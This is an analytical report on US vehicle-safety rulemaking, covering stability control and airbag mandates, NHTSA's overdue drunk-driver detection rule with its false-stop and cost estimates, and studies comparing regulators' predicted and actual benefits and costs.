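Both figures probably understate the rule's effect, because carmakers knew it was coming. In August 2005 Congress ordered a rule on preventing rollovers, so some of the growth from 2006 to 2008 may have been early compliance. If adoption had instead followed the 2003–05 trend, only about 15% of 2012 cars and 76% of 2012 light trucks would have had stability control. The rule therefore added between 35 and 85 percentage points to adoption in 2012 cars, and between 4 and 24 in light trucks. Even the low estimate for cars is a large increase in the use of a device that greatly reduces fatal rollovers.

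### Rules that follow the industry

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA moved from forcing new technology to spreading existing technology, and the stability control rule is part of their evidence. The agency adopted eight major rules between 2003 and 2013, seven of them on direct orders from Congress. Mashaw and Harfst found that all eight largely covered technology that carmakers were already installing, had promised to install or could easily add.

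The White House budget office reported that these rules cost between $3.7 billion and $7.3 billion a year and produced annual benefits of $11.2 billion to $19.1 billion. Mashaw and Harfst call these figures "almost certainly grossly inflated" as measures of what the rules achieved. The budget office repeats NHTSA's estimates without further analysis, and NHTSA doesn't try to predict what carmakers will do voluntarily unless it has direct evidence, such as production plans. The estimated benefits of a rule can therefore include those of equipment that carmakers would have installed anyway.

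They explain the change as a way to survive. A carmaker would struggle to convince a court that a device is impractical when its competitors already sell it, and Congress seldom objects to a rule that the industry accepts. Congress had also become cautious. Its 2005 highway law gave NHTSA until 2008 to finish rules on roof strength and side impacts that the agency already planned to finish by 2006.

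The record on stability control supports their suspicion for light trucks but not for cars. Airbags followed the opposite pattern, with light trucks lagging behind cars. When Congress required dual airbags in 1991, carmakers already planned to have them in 90% of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. Kahane's tables show that 89% of new cars had a passenger airbag that year, but only 15% of light trucks did. Light trucks reached nearly 100% in 1998, just before their deadline. Both rules increased adoption most in the class of vehicle that had fallen behind, a difference that an industry-wide average can hide.

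Mashaw and Harfst note that carmakers tend to introduce safety features in luxury models and take years to add them to cheaper ones. By speeding this up, a rule can give people with less money the same protection, even if the device would eventually have reached them.

However, NHTSA expected its rear camera rule to cost several times what the agency normally considers worthwhile per life saved. It estimated that the cameras would save 13 to 15 lives a year once every vehicle had them, at a net cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life.

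### Ratings, threats and the choice of technology

Safety ratings make it harder to tell what a rule or a pledge achieved. IIHS, the insurers' institute, began rating pedestrian braking in 2019 and later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced its original test of braking for other vehicles with a higher-speed test that uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. IIHS says carmakers have responded with much better systems than the pledge required. It has an interest in crediting its ratings, but they are a plausible reason for the improvement PARTS measured, along with cheaper sensors and better software.

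NHTSA's ratings also reflect differences between systems. PARTS found that models that failed the agency's braking tests prevented fewer crashes. The agency has since decided to make those tests stricter and add one for pedestrian braking, and it originally planned to start with 2026 models. Unlike a legal minimum, a rating can become stricter without forcing any model off the market, but it influences only carmakers whose buyers care about the result.

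The threat of regulation is harder to observe than a rating. In August 2006, carmakers agreed with NHTSA to install a device that stops a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake, which prevents children from setting a parked car rolling. Congress then turned the agreement into a law that took effect in 2010. Before it took effect, the industry expected 98% of 2009 cars to have the device. Carmakers may have signed the agreement partly because they expected a law, so this adoption may not have been entirely voluntary.

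Side airbags were in 33% of new cars in 2003 and 97% in 2009, two years before NHTSA began phasing in a side-impact test, which most carmakers would use the airbags to pass. During those six years, the insurers' institute published its first side-impact ratings, carmakers pledged to improve head protection by 2009, and NHTSA proposed and issued the rule requiring the test. The installation figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the ratings, the pledge or the coming rule.

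Regulators also prefer to require technologies that have already succeeded. This makes mandates look both effective, because the required devices work and reach every car, and unnecessary, because the devices were spreading before the rules took effect. Comparing required devices with voluntary ones is misleading because the two groups differed from the start.

### Where voluntary adoption stalled

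A better comparison follows one device that the law required in some vehicles but not others. Side door beams are metal bars inside a door that keep it from collapsing inward in a crash. NHTSA required cars to meet a door-strength standard from January 1973, and carmakers did so by using beams. The standard did not cover light trucks, which many of the same companies built.

According to Kahane, no new light trucks had side door beams through model year 1990. The share rose to 11% in 1991, 13% in 1992 and 19% in 1993. NHTSA extended the standard to light trucks from September 1993, and every 1994 model had the beams. Carmakers had known how to make them for about twenty years, so the delay was not due to a lack of technology or experience. Even the small increase from 1991 may have come from carmakers preparing for the rule.

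Shoulder belts for the outer rear seats of light trucks showed a similar but less extreme pattern. They were in 20% of 1990 models, 32% of 1991 models, and all 1992 models, when a federal requirement took effect.

But carmakers sometimes install safety devices that no standard requires. Devices that tighten a seat belt and limit its force went from about 1% of new cars in 1997 to all of them in 2007. One likely reason is that they could improve a car's frontal crash rating, because the rating tests used belted dummies and measured the force on their chests. Door beams in pickups offered no such advantage, because buyers couldn't see them and NHTSA published no side-impact ratings for light trucks until the late 1990s.

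## The unmet US mandate for drunk-driver detection

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require drunk-driver detection in new cars, although no car on sale had it. The agency had three years to issue the rule. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, notes that NHTSA had still not issued it in late October 2026, almost two years after the deadline.

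### What section 24220 requires

The mandate is section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. A car can comply by identifying impairment from how a person drives, by detecting blood alcohol at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per deciliter, or by combining the two. When it detects impairment or alcohol at that level, it must "prevent or limit" driving. Detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action from the people in the car, so a breathalyzer that the driver has to blow into doesn't qualify.

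The law lets the Secretary of Transportation take up to three more years, until November 2027, if a standard can't yet meet the usual legal test for vehicle rules. Until NHTSA issues a standard, carmakers don't have to install the detection technology.

NHTSA has published three documents titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*: an advance notice in January 2024, a report to Congress that December and a second report to Congress in February 2026. In the notice, NHTSA asked the public for information but did not propose a rule. It said that engineers have no agreed definition of "impairment". The notice covered drowsy and distracted driving as well as alcohol, but left out other drugs because the technology was immature and nobody had suitable tests. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for the law, had predicted in its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology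 Fact Sheet* (2023) that the law would "eliminate deaths, injuries and crashes caused by impaired driving", which no alcohol sensor could do.

### Breath, touch and cameras

Researchers had been working on drunk-driver detection for 13 years when Congress mandated it. In 2008, NHTSA and a nonprofit, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, started the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety program. The program aims to design a breath sensor and a touch sensor that other companies can license.

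The breath sensor, mounted in places such as the steering column and the door panel, measures alcohol in the air near the driver. A passive version must distinguish the driver's breath from that of a drunk passenger. Several states have tested the program's sensors in state-owned vehicles, but the driver must breathe toward those sensors. The touch sensor sits in the steering wheel or ignition switch and shines light into the skin to estimate alcohol in the tissue beneath.

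Camera systems detect signs of impairment in the driver's eyes and face, but they can't measure alcohol. The software may also use data from the car, such as swerving within a lane. Many new cars already have cameras that detect drowsiness or inattention, so this could be the cheapest approach. But a tired driver can look much like a drunk one, and some of the evidence appears only after the car is moving. At highway speed, no response is as safe as keeping the car from moving in the first place, because stopping in the lane could cause a crash.

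By December 2024, NHTSA had published a review of 331 detection technologies. None of those on sale could estimate a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during driving. The agency expected a breath sensor to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025 and to take another 18 to 24 months to build into cars. In February 2026, NHTSA reported that no system in production could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit and that its earlier findings had not materially changed.

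NHTSA also lacks a way to test compliance. A standard must be objective, a requirement the agency's crash-test dummy failed to meet in 1972. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on. Carmakers have little reason to install sensors before they know what the test will be.

### How many sober drivers the system would stop

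NHTSA's February 2026 report cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and another of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On those figures, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. Suppose every car had a system that was right 99.9% of the time, for sober and impaired drivers alike. The annual results would be:

| | Trips | Stopped | Allowed |
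|---|---|---|---|
| Sober driver | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired driver | 127 million | 126.9 million | 127,000 |

The system would stop about 354 million trips, and the driver would be sober in 64% of them. Sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones that a tiny error rate among them would produce more false stops than correct ones. With 289 million vehicles on the road, the average vehicle would wrongly stop its driver about once every 15 months.

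The estimate of impaired trips affects the proportion of false stops much more than their number. If people drove impaired ten times as often, sober drivers would account for only 15% of stops, but they would still be stopped about 226 million times.

NHTSA's estimate is lower than the 227 million errors calculated above, nearly all of which are false stops. The agency says that 99.9% accuracy could result in "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. It doesn't show how it reached this range, but several assumptions could produce it.

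The agency may have been considering only the first years of a mandate. New vehicles make up about one-eighteenth of the fleet each year, so one year's vehicles would produce about 13 million false stops annually, and five years' vehicles about 63 million. Or it may have assumed that errors happen mainly near the legal limit. A breath sensor is unlikely to read 0.08 for someone who has drunk nothing, so the 0.1% error rate might apply only to trips after some drinking. Two billion such trips a year, about 1% of the total, would produce two million errors. That assumption is less plausible for cameras, which could flag a tired driver who never drinks as drunk. The agency may also have assumed a lower error rate for sober drivers than for impaired ones, or it may have miscalculated.

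The next table shows how accurate a system would have to be with sober drivers, assuming that it still catches 99.9% of impaired ones and that every car has it:

| Accuracy with sober drivers | False stops a year | Share of stops that are false | One false stop per vehicle every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 64% | 15 months |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 15% | 13 years |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 2% | 127 years |
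| 99.99956% | 1 million | 0.8% | 289 years |

To keep false stops to one million a year, a system could wrongly stop only one in about 227,000 sober trips. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to even 99.9%.

Requiring two positive readings before the car acts could greatly reduce false stops. With a 99.9% accurate system, they would fall to about 227,000 a year if errors were independent, but many errors would probably repeat. If vapor from hand sanitizer caused one false reading, it might cause another a few seconds later. Carmakers could also set the sensor to act only well above 0.08, which would stop fewer sober drivers but miss some drunk ones. And because the law allows a car to "limit" driving, a false alarm might slow the car instead of preventing the trip.

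### Whether the technology is ready enough

MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* states that the technology "already exists today". Carmakers received a design package for the breath sensor in 2025. That September, the supplier Seeing Machines announced a camera system that detects alcohol impairment. In January 2026, its competitor Smart Eye said two Japanese models would have such a system in 2028. MADD also quotes General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, who said in 2023 that the technology was coming and would be "good for everyone".

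These claims don't directly contradict NHTSA's findings. Prototypes and designs exist, but the agency is asking for a passive system that is accurate at the legal limit and already in a production car. A supplier's announcement is weak evidence of accuracy, as the airbag suppliers' confidence in the early 1970s showed. Still, if NHTSA waits for production cars with such a system before it writes a rule, the mandate can do little to get those cars built.

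The case for accepting an imperfect device rests on the number of deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal limit, about 30% of all US road deaths. The figure for 2024 was 11,904, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). MADD cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. MADD expects the breath sensor to cost $150 to $200 per car at first, and camera software to cost as little as a few dollars on cars that already have the hardware.

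At $200 each for 16 million new vehicles, breath sensors would cost $3.2 billion a year. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million, so the sensors would eventually justify their price if they saved about 230 lives a year. False stops could cost much more. If the technology saved 10,000 lives a year, the benefit would be $141 billion. Subtracting the cost of the sensors leaves about $600 for each of the 227 million false stops. A false stop that meant a taxi fare and a lost hour would usually cost less than that. On these assumptions, even a 99.9% accurate system could be worth having, although drivers might tolerate it no better than they did the seat-belt interlock.

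The estimate of 10,000 lives also applies only when nearly every car on the road has a working system. MADD originally expected equipped cars from 2026 or 2027, allowing carmakers two or three years after the final rule. If NHTSA issued the rule in November 2027, the first cars would go on sale around 2030 on the same schedule, and half the fleet would have the system around 2040 or slightly later.

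Critics favor ignition interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions. These devices require the driver to blow into a tube before starting the car. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, calls them accurate and puts the cost at less than $4 a day. That could exceed $1,400 a year, far more than a $200 sensor, but only convicted drivers would need one. The commentary concedes that many, perhaps most, drivers ordered by courts to install an interlock don't. Interlocks for past offenders also can't stop someone the police have never caught.

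Safety ratings offer a way to try the technology before requiring it. Europe's main car-rating program planned to award points for detecting impairment from mid-2026. The insurers' institute plans to make features that address risky behavior, such as impaired driving, part of its top award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding the technology to its own consumer information. Cars equipped to earn better ratings would give regulators crash records and error rates from ordinary use, which they had before requiring stability control but not before requiring airbags. Carmakers could also start with systems that only warn the driver, which would make early mistakes less serious.

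### Privacy and the attempts at repeal

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that officials or hackers could use it to disable a car remotely. Reason Foundation opposes the mandate but says that nobody is designing the technology to work that way. MADD (2026) points out that the law doesn't authorize remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data. But that doesn't forbid these things, and a carmaker might want to keep the data for its own purposes. An explicit ban on storing or transmitting the results would answer much of this objection. MADD has said it would work with members of Congress on privacy concerns.

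A privacy ban wouldn't help a sober driver whose car won't move. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky has argued that a system could misjudge a safe driver and disable the car in dangerous conditions, according to CBT News' *House rejects anti-drunken driving technology*. Representatives Scott Perry and Chip Roy have raised due-process concerns, since a machine would restrict someone's driving without a hearing.

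Massie first tried to block funding for the mandate in November 2023, but the House rejected his amendment 229 to 201 (The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2023)). His second attempt, in January 2026, failed by a wider margin, 164 to 268 (House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026)). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that 57 Republicans voted against the 2026 amendment. Meanwhile, Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill to speed up the technology's rollout.

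Opponents kept trying. Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, each proposed a single sentence repealing section 24220. In July, Perry was promoting a separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

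Opponents of the mandate had more success in committee. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transportation funding bill that would deny money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). MADD says that the amendment, which had a Democratic cosponsor, would instead provide that the Secretary "may study" the technology. If the bill became law, NHTSA would still have a legal duty to issue the rule but no money to work on it that year. Carmakers deciding whether to invest in sensors now have to consider the chance that the mandate will disappear, much as they did with airbags in the 1970s.

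### Other overdue vehicle rules

NHTSA is late with many simpler rules too. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in three transportation acts. The count comes from the December 2024 edition of NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024). Together with the February 2024 edition, it shows this progress:

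| Act | Rules ordered | Completed by December 2023 | Completed by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| 2015 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| 2021 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **57** | **32** | **38** |

The number may have risen since, because NHTSA planned to finish rules on rear seat belt reminders and child-seat anchors in early 2025. But in November 2025, Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter that Congress had received no status report all year. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, was still asking when the next report would come out.

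A requirement can count as "completed" even if cars have no new device. One of the 38 required NHTSA to publish an advance notice about seatback safety, which it did. Others dealt with whistleblowers and record-keeping. The automatic emergency braking standard also counts as complete, although NHTSA has since proposed delaying it by two years.

NHTSA missed the deadline for the drunk-driver detection rule, as it had for earlier rules. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) examined 22 rules that Congress ordered in 2012 and 2015 and found that NHTSA had issued six by April 2022. All six were late, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA's own list has 46 rules from the same two acts, so completion rates based on the two lists aren't directly comparable. Even so, Congress had little reason to expect NHTSA to issue a rule on an unproven technology within three years.

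In its December 2024 report, NHTSA cited a lack of suitable technology for only two of its unfinished rules: drunk-driver detection and an alert for children left in back seats. For most of the others, it cited unfinished research, public comments or competing work. Congress also made some of the work harder. Its 2015 order on tire-pressure monitors required a system that drivers could reset after changing or rotating tires, but not in a way that stopped it from detecting a badly underinflated tire. Nine years later, NHTSA was still working out how to meet both requirements.

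NHTSA often misses deadlines for ordinary rules, so its delay on the drunk-driver detection rule is weak evidence that the technology is impossible. The accuracy figures and the lack of production systems are much better evidence that it isn't ready.

The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026, a 30% cut. GAO has recommended better scheduling of the research and drafting that come before a proposed rule. NHTSA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) includes a section on project scheduling. Better scheduling could speed up the many rules waiting for staff time or routine research, but section 24220 also depends on a sensor that works.

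## How often regulations deliver their predicted benefits

Supporters of drunk-driver detection expect it to save more than 10,000 lives a year. One way to judge that forecast is to see how earlier ones turned out. Economists have compared predictions with results for several dozen American rules and a smaller number of European ones, covering subjects from pesticides and workplace dust to air conditioners and airbags. Most of these rules did some good, but the predictions were often far off, and predicted benefits were much more often too high than too low.

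### Predicted and measured benefits

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a White House review by the Office of Management and Budget, compares federal agencies' forecasts for 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996 with estimates that agencies or academics published after the rules had been in effect for several years. The budget office called a forecast accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it. "Benefits" usually meant physical results, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented.

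| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | No later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

For 15 rules, the later estimate covered only benefits or only costs, and the office assumed that the other had matched the forecast. Leaving those rules out barely changes the proportions in the last row.

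Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts were for pesticide bans, which makes the total less impressive. The office counted the reduction in pesticide use as the benefit, so any ban that stayed in force met its forecast by definition, whether or not fewer people became ill.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, overestimated the benefits of 11 of its 12 graded rules. Later studies found no benefit from three of them, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation. The budget office found that NHTSA had the best record of any agency, but NHTSA still overestimated the benefits of five of its eight rules and underestimated those of two.

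A grade can also depend on which prediction the reviewer checks. The budget office checked the share of rear impacts that the third brake light prevented, and recorded the light's benefits as overestimated by a factor of eight. The light would have passed if the office had checked property damage or injuries instead.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports nine newer case studies, which together contain 34 comparisons of predicted with actual benefits or costs. Predicted benefits were too high in ten comparisons, too low in six and accurate in six. Predicted costs were too high in ten, too low in two and accurate in none. Morgenstern describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate both.

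One rule in that set covered toxic releases from pulp and paper mills. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the predicted amount, and releases of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half the predicted amount. There was no detectable drop in fine particles. Another study evaluated a food safety rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs. It compared infections from the strain found in eggs with infections from strains common in poultry but not in eggs, and did not show that the rule had any effect.

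The two reviews define "accurate" slightly differently. Morgenstern measured the 25% margin from the actual result, whereas the budget office measured it from the forecast. If an agency predicts 100 fewer injuries and there are 78 fewer, the result is 22% below the forecast, so the budget office would call the forecast accurate. But the forecast is 28% above the result, so Morgenstern would call it too high.

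### How the success rate depends on the criterion

The budget office's grades can produce very different success rates. The next table covers 25 rules with a grade for benefits. It leaves out the 13 pesticide rules and a 1982 bumper standard, which loosened an existing rule to make cars cheaper and wasn't meant to reduce harm.

| Criterion | Rules that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced harm at all | up to 22 | up to 88% |
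| Delivered at least half the predicted benefit | 9 to 13 | 36–52% |
| Delivered at least 75% of the predicted benefit | 8 | 32% |
| Came within 25% of the prediction, above or below | 6 | 24% |

The first figure is an upper limit because the office noted that only three rules had no benefit at all, but didn't confirm that all the others helped. OSHA, for instance, later dropped its limits on cotton dust outside the textile industry after deciding there was no significant risk. The second row is a range because the office recorded four overestimates without giving their size.

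A supporter of regulation could therefore say that nearly nine in ten of these rules worked, while an opponent could say that only one in four did what its agency promised. Adding the pesticide rules back would raise the lowest figure from 24% to 47%. The third row, which covers about a third of the rules, is closest to this report's test of reduced harm, since a rule that beats its forecast should pass that test.

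A rule can fail that test and still be worth adopting. The driver's airbag delivered only about 40% of its predicted benefit but may have been worth its cost. The Office of Management and Budget argues that agencies would have made many of the same decisions had they known the true figures, because they had few realistic alternatives or the benefits far exceeded the costs.

### Predicted and measured costs

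Researchers have studied costs more than benefits. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) examined 28 environmental and workplace rules, a few of them from US states and other countries. Agencies' forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range of error or, when the forecast was a single figure, within 25% of that figure.

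The pattern was different for unit costs, meaning the cost of each unit of pollution removed. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, found that the EPA overestimated unit costs three times and underestimated them four times. OSHA overestimated them three times and underestimated them twice. State and foreign agencies overestimated them for six of their seven rules.

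A made-up example shows how an agency can get the unit cost right and the total wrong. Suppose 100 factories each have to remove 75 tons of pollution at a cost of $200,000. The agency predicts a total cost of $20 million for 7,500 tons, or about $2,700 a ton. If half the factories ignore the rule, the total cost is only $10 million, but the rule removes only 3,750 tons. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." The cost per ton hasn't changed, so the total is below the forecast only because half the required reduction didn't happen.

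It is hard to say whether OSHA overestimated or underestimated the cost of its rule on coke ovens, which give off dangerous fumes. Companies spent far less than OSHA had predicted, mainly because many didn't fully comply. But the Office of Management and Budget judged the forecast too low, because the engineering controls that OSHA wanted turned out not to be feasible.

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), EPA economist Simpson questioned whether cost forecasts are biased. All ten surveys Simpson reviewed had found more overestimates than underestimates, but some averaged the ratio of predicted to actual cost, which is misleading. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the agency predicts the average, $100 million. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the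 forecast is unbiased.

Counting overestimates can also be misleading, because if most rules turn out fairly cheap and a few extremely expensive, an unbiased forecast will be too high most of the time. In one of Simpson's illustrations, 59% of outcomes fall below the average. But that much skew would produce a split as uneven as 14 overestimates to 3 underestimates only about one time in 20, so skew probably doesn't fully explain the results that Harrington and colleagues found. Incomplete compliance is likely part of the explanation.

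Simpson found only 18 rules, from four countries, with usable figures for both predicted and actual total cost. Only one was an EPA rule. Across the 18, each additional dollar of predicted cost corresponded to about 95 cents of actual cost. That isn't significantly different from a dollar, but with so few rules the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77 cents to $1.13. The errors on individual rules were much larger. Forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost, and Simpson considered this inaccuracy a bigger problem than any bias.

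Simpson summarizes European reviews, which also cover costs. A British review of eight rules found that five cost forecasts were too high, two were too low and one was about right. In a study of five European Union rules, four forecasts were at least double the actual cost. In the Netherlands, five of eight forecasts were too high, but the combined forecast of just over €12 billion was only 13% above the actual total. The researchers attributed this greater accuracy to the country's relatively good statistics.

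The most recent of these reviews, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules to find out why forecasts go wrong. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways that differed substantially from what the EPA had expected. Other common causes of error were reliance on engineering models, wrong assumptions about what companies were already doing and a failure to anticipate new technology. Only a few of the studies estimated a rule's total cost, so the review doesn't show how often the EPA's totals were right.

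### Do regulators oversell their rules?

Critics of regulation argue that agencies exaggerate the value of rules they want to issue. The Office of Management and Budget notes that its results fit this theory, and the benefit forecasts do, with 19 overestimates and 2 underestimates. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 4,500 samples. But 11 of the 19 overestimates came from OSHA. Without OSHA, the split is 8 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

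The cost forecasts give little sign that agencies skew estimates to sell their rules, which would lead them to understate costs as well as overstate benefits. Among the rules whose benefits were overestimated, the budget office also graded the cost forecasts for 13. It found six too low, five too high and two accurate. Harrington and colleagues found many more overestimates of total cost than underestimates, and they reject the idea that the EPA and OSHA systematically understate costs.

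Agencies often use old information about what companies are doing, which can lead them to overestimate both the benefits and the costs of a rule. If half the factories have already installed the required filter by the time a rule takes effect, the rule will cost less and achieve less than predicted. Several of Morgenstern's cases fit this pattern. Costs and benefits also fall below predictions when some companies don't comply.

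Benefits can also fall short of forecasts when agencies don't exaggerate, because agencies tend to issue the rules with the highest predicted benefits. Suppose ten proposed rules would each prevent 100 injuries, but imprecise forecasts predict 60 for five of them and 140 for the other five. If the agency issues only rules that it expects to prevent at least 120 injuries, it will issue the five with high forecasts, and each will prevent 29% fewer injuries than predicted. The ten forecasts were right on average, but nobody will check the five low ones because those rules were not issued. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in public construction, where planners tend to choose components whose costs they have underestimated.

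So the counts support the claim that regulators promise too much, at least about benefits. They don't show that regulators do it on purpose.

### Does industry exaggerate costs because it ignores innovation?

Supporters of regulation argue that companies predict ruinous costs and then find cheap ways to comply. The evidence that industry forecasts are too high is strong. Simpson cites a 1997 study of 12 rules in which industry overestimated the cost every time, and in 11 cases its estimate was more than double the actual cost. Carmakers' early estimates for airbags were also too high. When researchers have compared industry and EPA forecasts for vehicle and fuel rules, the EPA's have generally been closer to the actual price changes.

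The evidence that agencies also overestimate costs is weaker. In the Office of Management and Budget's sample, cost forecasts were too high for 16 rules and too low for 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the overestimates came from one study of energy standards for appliances, whose prices fell faster than expected, and excluding them leaves 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates.

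Innovation clearly reduced some costs. When the government limited sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990, analysts assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85% of the gas, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Industry had predicted costs as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. But about two million tons of the reduction in emissions came from changes unrelated to the rule, including railroad deregulation, which made low-sulfur coal cheaper to transport.

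Some rules use economic incentives, such as tradable sulfur dioxide permits, and let companies choose how to comply. Harrington and colleagues studied eight such rules and found that agencies had overestimated the unit cost of seven. Flexible rules reward companies for finding cheaper methods, so innovation should lower costs most under these rules. Most of the mandates in this report give companies less freedom to choose how to comply.

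Companies often win delays of several years by predicting disaster, and they can use that time to develop cheaper equipment. Their prediction then looks absurd, although it might have been roughly right for the original deadline. Harrington and colleagues also point out a problem with the idea that innovation reliably lowers costs. If it did, public works such as stadiums and highways should often come in under budget, but they are notorious for going over.

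Industry's incentive to exaggerate is enough to explain most of its overestimates. Companies may also overestimate because they fail to foresee their own inventions, but counting the forecasts that were too high can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why there is no single base rate

There is little reason to think the evaluated rules are typical, so we cannot infer from them that a new rule has about a one-in-three chance of delivering its predicted benefits.

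Researchers have evaluated very few rules. The Office of Management and Budget had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980, about 400 of which imposed costs on businesses or state and local governments. Its 47 cases were less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the years they covered. In *Regulatory policy*, Lutter (2013) surveyed much of the same literature and found suitable retrospective analyses for only five rules, all from NHTSA.

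Researchers have evaluated so few rules that the overall success rate could be very low or very high. Suppose an agency has issued 400 rules, researchers have evaluated 40, and 10 of those delivered the benefits the agency predicted. The success rate among evaluated rules is 25%, but the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if every unevaluated rule failed, to 92.5%, if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't rule them out from the 40 evaluations unless researchers chose those rules at random.

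Researchers study rules that have good data, which favors rules on power plants because the plants report their emissions and fuel use in detail. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, 11 were about the sulfur dioxide program alone. Rules on fuels and rules with tradable permits are probably overrepresented too. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists also like to study permits because economists came up with the idea. Morgenstern's project was originally meant to evaluate whole classes of rules to avoid this bias, but the data couldn't be obtained.

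The result depends heavily on which cases are in the sample. The budget office found that benefit-cost ratios were worse than predicted in 22 cases and better in 14. Harrington and colleagues had found no such tendency, but their sample included nine cases in which no US federal agency had made the forecast, and the ratio was better than predicted in seven of them. Adding those nine to the budget office's 47 would give 21 better and 22 to 24 worse, which is close to even.

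Harrington re-examined the budget office's comparison in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and thought it only slightly less flawed than another report that the paper calls "deeply problematic". According to Carrier Management (2013), a Harrington study of 61 rules found that the predicted benefit-cost ratio was accurate for 16, while the actual ratio was better than predicted for 24 and worse for 21. Agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 of the 28 rules that Harrington and colleagues examined are also among the budget office's 47.

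A rule's benefits are also uncertain because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) points out that some of the expected benefits may happen anyway. For example, a rule might be forecast to prevent 300 injuries, and injuries might then fall from 1,000 to 700. The rule prevented all 300 if injuries would otherwise have stayed at 1,000, but only 100, a third of the forecast, if they would have fallen to 800 anyway.

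### Rules that depended on new technology

Reviews of this kind are especially likely to miss technology-forcing mandates that fail. The budget office included only rules that had been in effect for several years. A rule that an agency never issues, or withdraws because nobody can comply, has no results to measure. The drunk-driver detection law couldn't be included in such a review today.

Five of the 25 rules in the earlier table concern technology that wasn't on sale in a suitable form when regulators first tried to require it. Two are for airbags, and the others are for controls on coke ovens and lead smelters and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs). Of the remaining 20 rules, mostly diffusion mandates and ordinary limits or work practices, seven (35%) delivered at least 75% of the predicted benefit.

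The CFC rule achieved its predicted benefit. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the chemical that would replace CFCs in car air conditioners, but most new American cars with air conditioning used it within a few years of 1991. Under the smelter rule, OSHA expected new smelting methods to reduce the lead in the air, but they never became practical, and the only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Companies instead gave workers respirators, which provided some protection, but airborne lead remained extremely high for years. More than a decade after issuing the coke-oven and smelter rules, OSHA still couldn't enforce its limits through engineering controls.

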